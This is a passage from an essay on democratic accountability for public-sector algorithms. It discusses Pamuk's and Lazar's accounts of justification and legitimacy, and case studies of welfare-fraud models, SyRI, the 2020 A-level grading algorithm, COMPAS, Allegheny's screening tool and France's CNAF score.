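Somebody therefore has to translate. Officials often can't, because they don't understand the systems they have bought, so they hire outside experts, who frequently work for the company that built the tool. These experts decide what officials and the public hear, but they have interests of their own and voters cannot dismiss them. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, describes the related problem of "many hands". When a public body and several private firms each make some of the decisions behind a system, it is hard to find anyone who can answer for the whole. An accurate explanation of why one person lost their benefits may leave out the suppliers and data sources.

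There is some evidence that disclosure favours people who are already well informed. Galasso (2026), in *Communicative Transparency by Design*, cites an experiment by Moon, Kim and Jung on short-video platforms. Adding explanations or user controls made people who knew a lot about algorithms more satisfied with the platform and more likely to see it as transparent and legitimate, but had no such effect on people who knew little. The experiment only partly supports Pamuk, because it measured impressions, and a better impression of a platform does not always benefit the user.

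Voters already depend on experts in other areas. Most couldn't audit their city's budget, but they accept this because the opposition, the local newspaper and the state auditor can all find their own accountants, who are willing to contradict the city's. So the argument is strongest against disclosures that only the supplier can interpret, and much weaker where independent experts have access and some reason to disagree with each other. Pamuk grants that transparency gives citizens more power than total secrecy would, but she denies that it is enough without other checks, including checks on the experts.

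### Five things that officials could justify

According to Pamuk, citizens need a justification of the system. Political philosophers disagree about what public justification should achieve. Followers of John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas ask whether every citizen would accept the reasons for a law under idealised conditions, and Reuben Binns has applied this test to algorithms. Pamuk objects that this standard is out of reach for actual citizens and so leaves them with very little to do. She treats justification as part of ordinary politics. Officials defend their choices in public, in partisan terms if they like, and are not expected to convince everyone. Citizens question them and can punish them for bad answers.

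Five aspects of an automated decision could need defending. The right-hand column applies them to the fraud score.

| What officials could justify | What this means in the welfare case |
|---|---|
| The individual decision | Why it was appropriate to investigate this claimant |
| The rule | Why late reports and a shared address should raise the score |
| The chosen metric | Why the model predicts confirmed fraud, and not money lost or benefits underpaid |
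| The training | Where the old cases came from, and how well the model learned from them |
| The effects on society | Who gets investigated, who gains, and which groups end up worse off |

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure mostly address individual decisions and the rule used to make them. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the metric, the training and the effects on society, and calls the resulting account a *system-level justification*. It covers the data, the algorithm, the people who operate it and the outcomes together.

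Pamuk's main reason is that nobody may be able to justify the rule. Suppose a child protection model rates a child as high-risk because of a parent's postcode and shopping habits. The pattern might be real, but the engineers and officials may not know why it holds, and publishing more about the model won't help them. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr conclude that US administrative law does not require an intuitive link between inputs and decisions. Pamuk thinks they may be right about the law, but that democratic accountability requires more. Officials may be unable to explain why the postcode matters, but they can explain the choice of target, data and balance between two kinds of error, because people made those choices.

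Pamuk also thinks the other tests are too easy to pass. An algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, so it will nearly always treat like cases alike, even when it moves a burden onto people who never had it before. In this respect, adopting a machine-learning system is like adopting a new policy. Pamuk borrows a distinction between two kinds of accountability from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. *Forensic* accountability means judging conduct by existing norms, as a court does. *Agent-centred* accountability means that someone who acts on other people's behalf answers to them, and they decide what standards to apply. Voters judge a new budget in the second way, asking more than whether it is legal, and Pamuk argues that they should judge a new algorithm the same way.

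This case for the system level is convincing, but the case for moving attention away from the rule holds only if the rule is impossible to understand or defend. The fraud model's rule can be understood and defended. Anyone can read the four-row table, and the use of a shared address may well be the worst thing about the scheme. If cities bought readable models, as Rudin recommends, voters could demand a defence of the rule as well as the rest of the system.

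### "Catch and Revoke"

Pamuk tests the proposal on a US visa policy. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced "Catch and Revoke", under which the State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those the tool identified. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government at first cited the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, but later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show students the evidence against them or explain what part the AI tool had played.

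A student might receive a counterfactual explanation that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted the phrase "Zionist settlers". The explanation could be true, and other students could act on it by deleting their own posts. But it would frighten people out of speaking without giving anyone a reason to think the policy was right.

Technical disclosure might reveal which language model the tool was built on and list the phrases that weighed most heavily. Pamuk imagines that the list includes verses from the Quran. Many readers would suspect bias, but they could not tell whether the tool treats any such verse as a sign of terrorism or only reacts to verses in certain contexts. They would have to ask an expert, who might not know either.

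For a system-level justification, the government would have to answer questions such as these:

- How did the developers define "terrorist", "pro-Hamas" and "antisemitic", and what examples did they use?
- Whose posts did they train the tool on, and did they look for support for every kind of terrorist group or only one?
- Does the tool affect people from some countries more than others?
- How many students is the government willing to expel by mistake in order to catch one real supporter of terrorism?

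People don't need technical training to argue about the answers. They can object that the definitions cover ordinary political dissent, that the policy discriminates against Muslim countries, or that universities can't work properly when students are afraid to talk.

The State Department has since offered a justification of sorts for its visa revocations in general. *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026) reports the department's statement that the visa holders had broken the terms of their visas, committed crimes, called for violence against Americans or endangered national security, among other things. The department attributed most of the revocations to "criminal activity". Nearly everyone accepts the norms behind this list, so it can't help the public judge whether the AI tool is any good. The list omits how many cases began with software reading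 a student's posts, and how often the software misread them.

By the end of the same month, the federal judge Noël Wise had ruled against the government, telling it that freedom of speech "belongs to the people", as Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*. This is forensic accountability, since the judge applied a constitutional standard that long predated the tool. If the government may not deport students for their speech, it does not matter how accurately the tool identifies them.

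The ruling points to a weakness in the agent-centred view. If officials answer to the citizens in whose name they act, foreign students, who can't vote, have to hope that enough citizens care about them. A majority might read a complete and honest justification of "Catch and Revoke" and approve. Pamuk presents political accountability as a supplement to court challenges over rights, and for people who can't vote, the courts may matter more.

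### A justification for the fraud score

The city's system-level justification could fit on one page. All the figures here are invented.

> We use a computer model to choose which welfare claims to check for fraud. The council promised voters that it would cut losses from fraud, so we built this before any tool to find people we underpay. The model learned from old investigations. Our investigators chose those cases themselves and mostly visited crowded homes, so the model may exaggerate the risk in shared housing. This year we will also check 200 claims at random to test this. We investigate everyone who scores above 0.60. Last year that meant 500 people. Their scores implied that about 400 had committed fraud, but we confirmed it in only 300 cases. We recovered €900,000 and spent €350,000. The council accepts two investigations that find no fraud for every three that do. We keep paying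 people while we investigate them. Everyone we investigated shares an address with other people, although only one claimant in six does. We believe the money recovered justifies this for another year. The welfare committee approved the scheme, and its chair is responsible for it. The committee will hear objections in public in May. It can raise the threshold, remove the address from the model or end the scheme.

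The statement mentions no parameters. A determined reader could have worked out from the four-row table and the threshold that everyone under investigation shares an address, but most people would learn it only if someone told them. The tenants' association can now campaign on that fact, and a councillor who wants tougher enforcement can point out that people who live alone can file late for years without triggering an investigation. In a year, anyone can ask whether the city carried out its random checks.

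It won't satisfy the claimant, who still needs a letter about their own case and a caseworker to talk to. Some voters won't be satisfied either, because the promise to cut fraud is a partisan reason that won't persuade someone who thinks underpayment is the greater scandal. Pamuk would see nothing wrong with that, since the point is to let these voters see what the council chose and vote accordingly.

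### What people in power owe, according to Lazar

The philosopher Seth Lazar reaches a similar conclusion in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), but starts from power, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI concentrates this power. The head of a company that sells risk scores to courts can tell the engineers to prefer one measure of fairness over another, and so affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could do that without going through a legislature or the courts.

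Lazar thinks that good ends are not normally enough to make the use of power permissible. The power must also have *procedural legitimacy* and *proper authority*. It has procedural legitimacy when the powerful stay within limits, follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike and face challenge when they go wrong. It has proper authority when the right people exercise it, typically because those subject to it authorised them through a democratic process. Both conditions depend on Lazar's publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the conditions are met.

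Lazar gives the example of a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them claims to be a constable and orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. Neither you nor any bystander can check the claim. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority, because authority that nobody can verify doesn't give anyone a reason to obey.

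Those who hold power must be able to explain their decisions. They owe this partly to the people whose freedom the decisions restrict but primarily to the whole political community, since everyone has a stake in who exercises power and how. This makes the duty easier to meet in some ways. An institution does not have to explain every decision to everyone, as long as it could do so on request. It can aim its explanations at a reasonably competent citizen instead of tailoring them to each person. Where a public explanation would defeat the decision's purpose, as when a military uses AI against an enemy, the institution can explain itself to elected representatives in private.

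Lazar and Pamuk disagree about whether a justification is enough. Lazar argues that it isn't, because an institution can have a good defence of a decision it reached improperly. The city might defend an investigation by pointing to the claimant's late reports when an employee had chosen the claimant out of spite. To rule this out, citizens need to know which rules and evidence the system used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised each step. Pamuk replies that such tests assess only procedure, and that the algorithm the UK used to award exam grades during the Covid-19 pandemic would have passed them, although the public rightly found it unfair. This reply is slightly unfair to Lazar, who treats good ends as a separate condition that the grading algorithm could have failed, but he says much less about how citizens would judge those ends.

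The city's one-page statement shows why a public would want both. It discloses who bears the burden of the scheme, which a check on procedure could easily miss, but not whether the council had the legal power to give claimants' files to a software company or whether caseworkers apply the 0.60 threshold to everyone.

Lazar also explains why people tolerate opaque AI in some settings, as the English citizens' juries did in stroke and kidney care. Doctors can test a medical system in controlled trials, patients have grounds for trusting their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. These advantages are all weaker for a fraud score, not least because the city and the claimant want different things.

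The duty also applies to some private companies. Governments have left much online copyright enforcement to large platforms, which risk liability if they leave pirated material up and so tend to remove too much. Lazar thinks these platforms govern on the public's behalf and should meet much the same standards as a public agency doing the same job. In his view, users don't waive these standards by agreeing to the terms and conditions, because most people have no reasonable alternative.

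### Transparency that people can use

A statement can meet all these standards and still make no difference to the people it concerns. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) studies *civic AI*, the systems that cities use for things like benefits, parking fines and public safety. It calls transparency meaningful when someone can produce it with the technology, law and staff available, it connects with how the people affected experience the system, and it supports some action those people can take.

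Whether information helps people hold an AI system to account depends on who they are. Most individuals find both the freedom of information process and the documents it produces baffling. A committed local group can use the same process to get facts that its members care about and know how to use. Similarly, a good explanation of a medical system helps the clinician who uses it but means little to the patient. A city therefore can't certify its fraud model as "transparent" once and for all.

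For Murray-Rust and colleagues, action includes formal complaints that bind the organisation, bad publicity, correcting one's own data, helping to redesign the service and leaving it for another. Welfare claimants can't leave, which makes the other routes more important. Action can also begin when people realise they belong to a group the system is treating badly, and for this they need to find each other.

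The city's claimants may not have to wait for an institution to disclose anything. They could start by collecting their fraud letters in a shared folder. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, had no way to share information about the clients who hired them. Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon, a separate tool that let workers report on clients' behaviour. Murray-Rust and colleagues credit it with helping workers act together to get better jobs. The workers did this by pooling what each of them already knew, without anyone having to inspect an algorithm.

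The proposal supplies some of the institutions missing from Berry's account, such as user councils, appeal procedures and workshops in which residents help design a service. Murray-Rust and colleagues recognise that participation can be a sham, with officials consulting people and then ignoring them. Partly for this reason, they also favour *contestability*, which means building systems that people can dispute at every stage, from design to individual decisions. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees conflict as a permanent part of democracy and aims to turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their views. People can contest a decision without fully understanding how the system made it, so they don't have to wait for explanation methods to improve.

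This framework is conceptual and has not yet been tested much. It also relies on goodwill towards the public, which Murray-Rust and colleagues think it reasonable to expect from organisations that serve the public. Many city councils may have that goodwill, but assuming it would be risky for a student whose visa depends on "Catch and Revoke".

### Justification in bad faith

Officials who have to defend a system will look for the reason that sounds best. A city that bought its fraud model to close a budget gap can say it did so out of fairness to honest claimants. Since it is hard to tell whether a cited norm was the real motive, a duty to justify could produce little more than better-sounding reasons. Smith similarly worries that transparency can turn into paperwork that passes for compliance while people lose sight of the values transparency was meant to protect.

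Pamuk does not claim that system-level justifications will always empower the public, but the content of a justification can make bad faith harder. If the city has to publish its statement before it switches the system on, with a forecast of how many investigations will find nothing, it can't claim afterwards that it had expected 200 all along. Critics can also use an insincere reason. Once the mayor has announced that the model protects honest claimants, the 200 people whose investigations found nothing can ask how it protected them.

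However, this works only if somebody can penalize the mayor for a bad answer. Where no voters, court or superior can act on a complaint, a better justification just tells people more about what they can't change. Ananny and Crawford make this objection to transparency, and it applies to Pamuk's proposal too.

### Who has time for this

Most people will never read the city's statement, even at one page, and the city is only one of many institutions that score them. *Transparent to whom*, by Kemper and Kolkman, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, and that audience may not exist. Galasso cites a representative survey in Norway in which 40% of social media users reported no awareness that algorithms select what they see, and people can hardly demand reasons for something they haven't noticed.

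Lazar would answer that citizens need only be able to check, and that their representatives can do much of the checking. In practice, this would fall to tenants' associations, trade unions, journalists and opposition councillors. These are intermediaries too, and Pamuk has warned against depending on intermediaries. But a tenant who distrusts the association can vote to replace its committee, leave, or listen to a rival group, whereas tenants have no say over the supplier's consultants.

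A harder problem is that some people have many such organisations representing them and others have none. Homeowners are usually well represented, but people whom the city suspects of benefit fraud are not, and some of them will be reluctant to identify themselves at a public hearing. The groups that a duty to justify helps most could therefore be those that already know how to complain, unless the city also pays for claimants to have their own advisers.

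### Checking what officials say

The city says that it confirmed fraud in 300 cases out of 500. To check this, someone has to see the case files. If the city adds that its model ignores nationality, someone has to examine the inputs and find out whether another one, such as the language of the application form, stands in for nationality. Pamuk's questions about "Catch and Revoke" also require access to data. The public would have to take the government's word on whether the developers trained the tool on posts from many groups or mainly from one, unless someone outside the government could examine the dataset.

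There is strong reason not to read Pamuk's argument as a case against technical disclosure, and she describes transparency as a means to accountability. A public needs the justification to know what there is to argue about, and at least a few people with access to the model, the training data and the records to know whether the justification is true. Their access has to be direct, because a supplier can rig SHAP charts.

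The city could publish its statement and open its files to auditors chosen with help from claimants' groups, under rules that protect personal data. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, citing trade secrets, the council cannot prove that it is using the system fairly, and voters can ask it to justify the contract.

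## How citizens have challenged public algorithms

Amsterdam opened a fraud model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to outside scrutiny. The city chose a type of model that people can read, presented it to a council representing benefit claimants, listed it in a public register and gave journalists the code. It then tried the model on live applications and dropped it within the year. The case is a good test of what explanations contribute because few disputes over public algorithms are so fully documented.

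### A fraud model that people could read

Before Smart Check, a caseworker in Amsterdam read each welfare application and could pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to do the caseworker's initial screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

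The Dutch government used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam chose an *explainable boosting machine*. Training gives this kind of model a separate curve for each input, and the score comes from adding up one number from each curve:

log-odds of "worth investigating" = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

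Here b is a constant, x₁ might be the number of addresses the city has on file for the applicant, and f₁ is the curve that shows how much each number of addresses adds to or subtracts from the total. Such models can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as lateness and a shared address in the invented city. A last step turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the curves are the model, there is no question of whether they are faithful to it, as there is with SHAP or LIME. Rudin wants governments to use this kind of model.

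Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The designers left out gender and nationality and avoided stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The staff who reviewed flagged applications got an explanation too. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes a checklist of six questions. One was whether the three data points that most affected the score clearly pointed to something unlawful, which gave the caseworker something specific to disagree with. Staff at the national benefits office had known only that an application was high-risk, not why. Some told the accounting firm PwC that they might have searched extra carefully for a problem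 to confirm the score.

Applicants learned from the form that the city was using an algorithm. They could opt out, but nobody did. Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of the city commission on personal data, could not tell from the published documents whether the city told flagged applicants, who had the most reason to want an explanation, why the model had picked them.

### The claimants' council objects

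The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the model to it in late 2021 and took questions. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. Some variables were discriminatory, such as year of birth, which treated a person's age as a sign of fraud. The city would be processing a lot of personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. It was also using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

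On the second point, the council wrote in its letter that around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it called the algorithm "disproportionate". The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for errors, which are more common than fraud. But the council's objection is about how much intrusion a given number of errors can justify, and improving the curves would not settle that.

The developers removed age and cut the number of variables, so the presentation did help the council change the model. A list of inputs would have been enough for this, since people can object to the use of birth year without seeing a curve. The city did not take the council's main advice, which was to stop the project. Several other bodies the city consulted, including the consulting firm Deloitte and the personal data commission, had approved it.

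Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled asking whether the model would be to her advantage or disadvantage. Her question seems reasonable, and nobody could have answered it in early 2022.

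### Where the bias showed

Two months after the council's letter, the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were mistaken. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

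"More likely to be among the mistakes" can mean several things, and Lighthouse Reports sets out how the original model performed on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

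Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. The measures can disagree because the two groups' underlying rates differ. The figures imply that staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the gap may partly reflect how staff judged people.

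Officials decided to equalise the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. They retrained the model with different weights on the old cases. Among applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating, Western ones counted for more and non-Western ones for less. The adjustment was reversed for applicants with nothing to investigate. Retraining almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap on the fourth measure grew, as did the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not examined.

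Every curve in the model was open to inspection, but the curves could not reveal the bias by themselves, because a model's explanation covers only its inputs and nationality was not one of them. The curves showed how much an extra address added to the score, but not which groups had more addresses or how often their flags were mistaken. To find that out, the city had to link the model's output to people's nationality and then check the results by hand.

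### The pilot, and two accounts of how it went

The city tried Smart Check on live applications until August 2023. The model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, about a quarter. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and hardly improved the chance that an investigation would find something. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

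According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, and only the test for bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve, partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. The journalists also could not see individual records, for privacy reasons. They designed tests, the city ran them and sent back totals, and in some cases the city could not reproduce its own earlier figures.

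Part of the problem looks fixable, because the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. The reversal of the bias is less certain than it sounds. With 408 flags in total, chance could account for some of the 22% gap between women and men, so the city's description of "inconclusive" may have been fair.

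Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. He later told councillors, "I would have found it very difficult to justify", and they agreed to the decision in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's work.

Çapkurt points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the useful question is how much bias, and of which kind, is acceptable. The city had also tested its human caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When the city gave up Smart Check, it returned to using these caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Bias in either system did not surprise Van der Vliet, who wished the city had worked on benefit levels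 and paperwork instead.

The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but still contains the claim that the model can pick out applications worth investigating "better than a staff member". Residents cannot learn from the register why the city stopped the project.

### SyRI: a court case about what nobody could see

Challengers of another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), won partly because they had almost no information about how it worked. SyRI let public bodies pool their records on residents of selected areas and flag people for possible benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. When campaigners requested its risk criteria under freedom of information law, the ministry refused, arguing that disclosure would show potential lawbreakers exactly which data to concentrate on, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*.

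A coalition of civil rights groups, the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers took the state to court over SyRI. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to respect for private life. According to Çapkurt's summary, the law did not set out which facts could justify treating someone as a higher fraud risk, the state gave no insight into the algorithm or its indicators, and people did not learn that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves. The government did not appeal.

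The challengers had to show that the state had not given people enough information to find out whether SyRI was inaccurate or biased. They did not have to prove that it was, which would have been impossible without access to the system. The court required the state to justify the intrusion and refused to accept it on trust.

The ruling has also helped individuals. The Netherlands' highest court for social security cases has cited it for the principle that an authority must be able to tell a person why it singled them out for a check. In a case from Eindhoven, the city could not explain why it had regarded someone's address as suspicious, so the judges could not assess whether the profiling was lawful. But the same court accepts that cities may profile claimants under their general power to investigate. The ruling ended SyRI but left other schemes, including Smart Check, free to go ahead.

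### A-level grades: a rule that students could explain to each other

In 2020 England cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, a statistical model made little use of the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, and assigned them in rank order. If the calculation allowed a class one A*, only the top-ranked student could get it, however good the second student was.

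On 13 August nearly 40% of grades came out lower than teachers had predicted, and Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages. Students could understand without reading it that their school's past results had limited their own grades, and many could name the university place they had lost. Specialists who read the report found that Ofqual had used teachers' more generous predictions for very small classes, where the model was unreliable. These classes are more common at private schools. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

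Students protested outside the Department for Education, campaigners threatened legal action, and on 17 August the government let students keep whichever grade was higher, the model's or their teacher's. Explaining how the model worked mattered more here than in Amsterdam, because the small-class rule accounted for the pattern in the results. The campaign also had unusual advantages that welfare claimants who receive letters one at a time lack. Hundreds of thousands of families got bad news on the same morning, many of them had votes and access to the press, and the government had another set of grades ready to use.

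### COMPAS: good statistics and little change

Rudin's criticism of ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS works did not undermine the news organisation's finding that the tool's errors differed by race. In 2016 its reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been charged with new offences over the next two years. Among those who had not been charged, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

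Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Roughly six in ten of those rated as higher risk did reoffend, whether they were Black or white. Both sides were right, because ProPublica used the third measure in the Smart Check table and Northpointe used the fourth. Researchers soon proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot be equal on both measures and also miss the same share of reoffenders in each group. The proof rules out closing all three gaps completely, but a more accurate model can still narrow them all at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it writes, in its account of Amsterdam, that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

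In the same year, Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had sentenced to six years after referring to a COMPAS score, argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that the company did not disclose how it weighed the factors. The Hague court, by contrast, treated secrecy as a reason to stop using an algorithm. ProPublica's analysis changed how researchers think about fairness, but courts went on using COMPAS.

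### Allegheny: an open system that survived its critics

Since 2016, the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When somebody reports a concern about a child, the tool uses public records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which a call screener considers when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county was more open than most, and it held public meetings, commissioned an ethical review and published reports on the tool's design.

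Critics such as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks used this openness. Her *Automating Inequality* (2018) combined the published design with interviews with parents and staff. The tool could not predict abuse directly, so it predicted events such as a child's removal from home or another call to the hotline. Eubanks objected that such events also reflect who gets reported and investigated, and that the records came largely from public services, which poorer families use more. Her objections concern the target and training data, the kind of choices Pamuk wants officials to justify. The county later stopped predicting repeat calls.

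Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) then found, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, that the tool on its own would have sent investigators to Black children's families at a rate 20 percentage points higher than to white children's families. Human screeners, who could overrule the tool, narrowed the gap to 9 points. This is evidence against the tool but in favour of the way the county used it.

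Families still could not see their own scores, so parents could read how the system worked in general but could not learn how it had affected them. The county kept the tool throughout. Oregon had built a similar tool and dropped it in 2022, shortly after the Associated Press reported on the Allegheny research.

### A benefits score in a French court

Campaigners in France drew much of their evidence from a model's code. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of a score that the national family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to choose whom to check. The code contained the weight of each factor, so the group could see that having a low income or working while receiving a disability allowance raised a person's score. In 2024 it joined other organisations in asking France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, and according to the Pulitzer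 Center, the campaigners were still pursuing the case in June 2025.

CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. When an agency has not done such an audit, reading the model's weights may be the quickest way for outsiders to raise a serious suspicion of bias. This works when the objectionable factor is one of the model's inputs, as disability benefits were in France. Amsterdam's model did not use nationality as an input.

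### Which evidence did the work

| Case | What the challengers relied on most | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The list of inputs, then errors by group | City removed inputs, then ended the project |
| SyRI | The state's failure to disclose | Court struck down the law |
| A-levels | A simple account of the rule, results by school type, students' stories | Government reversed the grades in four days |
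| COMPAS | Errors by race | Courts added warnings and kept the tool |
| Allegheny | The choice of target, parents' testimony, screening rates by race | County revised the tool and kept it |
| French benefits score | Weights in the code | Case still in court in June 2025 |

In these disputes, statistics on whom the errors affected mattered more often than explanations of how the model worked. Producing these statistics required records of outcomes, which can matter more than access to the model. Explanations helped when they were simple enough to repeat or named an input that people could object to. Nobody appears to have won anything by using a SHAP chart or a counterfactual.

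However, the kind of evidence does not predict the result very well. Unequal error rates helped to end Smart Check, but COMPAS stayed in use despite them. Groot Wassink had to defend Smart Check before councillors who could put political pressure on him, and he had already promised to end it if it might discriminate. ProPublica had no comparable body to appeal to.

Journalism can also get too much credit for ending the use of an algorithm. The reporters asked Amsterdam for its records in January 2023. Their investigation helps explain why the pilot failed, but it appeared a year and a half after the pilot ended, so its publication cannot have caused the failure. Rotterdam is a similar case. Its model used 315 inputs, including language skills and caseworkers' subjective impressions, and the city referred the top tenth of its ranking for investigation. The Pulitzer Center credits a 2023 investigation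 by Lighthouse Reports with eventually forcing the city to suspend the system. But Lighthouse Reports (2023) says the city used the rankings from 2017 to 2021, which suggests that it had already stopped.

These cases became prominent because someone had the time, money or anger to pursue them. Several involve Lighthouse Reports. *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*, published by the European AI & Society Fund, one of Lighthouse Reports' funders, describes the organisation's work on a Swedish benefits model that discriminated against women and migrants, among others. Public knowledge of European welfare algorithms therefore depends partly on where a few reporters have looked. Pamuk cites a survey in which 45% of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning by 2020, and hardly any of those experiments are widely known.

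Some disputes never start because nobody outside the agency knows there is anything to dispute. Amsterdam's audit office concluded that three of the city's algorithms, including one for detecting illegal subletting, profiled people, although the city had said they did not. The auditors suspected that officials and suppliers disliked the word "profiling". Other disputes end privately when a caseworker overrules a score or a claimant gives up and repays money they did not owe. Agencies also drop systems without a public dispute. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, identified 61 systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled, often partly because of doubts about their effectiveness. We cannot tell from six famous disputes how often citizens succeed, or whether outcome statistics would work as well for people whom no journalist or lawyer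 has noticed.

### Participation without the power to refuse

The city presents Smart Check as a success for participation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizens played "a crucial role" because the developers acted on the Participation Council's advice and the politicians' final decision reflected its concerns. The council could describe it differently, because in March 2022 it asked the city to stop. The city instead used the council's objections to improve the model and went ahead with live applications a year later.

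Sloane, Moss and colleagues call this danger "participation-washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). An organisation asks people for their views, changes some details and then presents the result as something they helped to make. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues similarly warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that organisations can co-opt participation to make a project look legitimate. The criticism only partly fits Amsterdam. The staff seem to have wanted real advice, and removing age from the model was more than a cosmetic change. But the council advised on whether to build the model at all, and the city treated this as advice on how to build it.

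Even elected politicians had trouble asking whether an AI system should be used at all. City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. The citizens' juries on explanation were similarly limited because jurors could choose between three AI systems but could not choose to have none.

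Research on participatory projects suggests that this is normal. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that most projects consulted people about the design, but few gave them a say in whether or why to build the system. Participants who do have that power tend to get it by controlling something the developer needs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that Birhane and colleagues discuss, collected the recordings needed for speech recognition in its language and kept control of them, so it could set terms for outside companies or turn them away. Amsterdam already had its claimants' data, so they had no similar leverage over the city.

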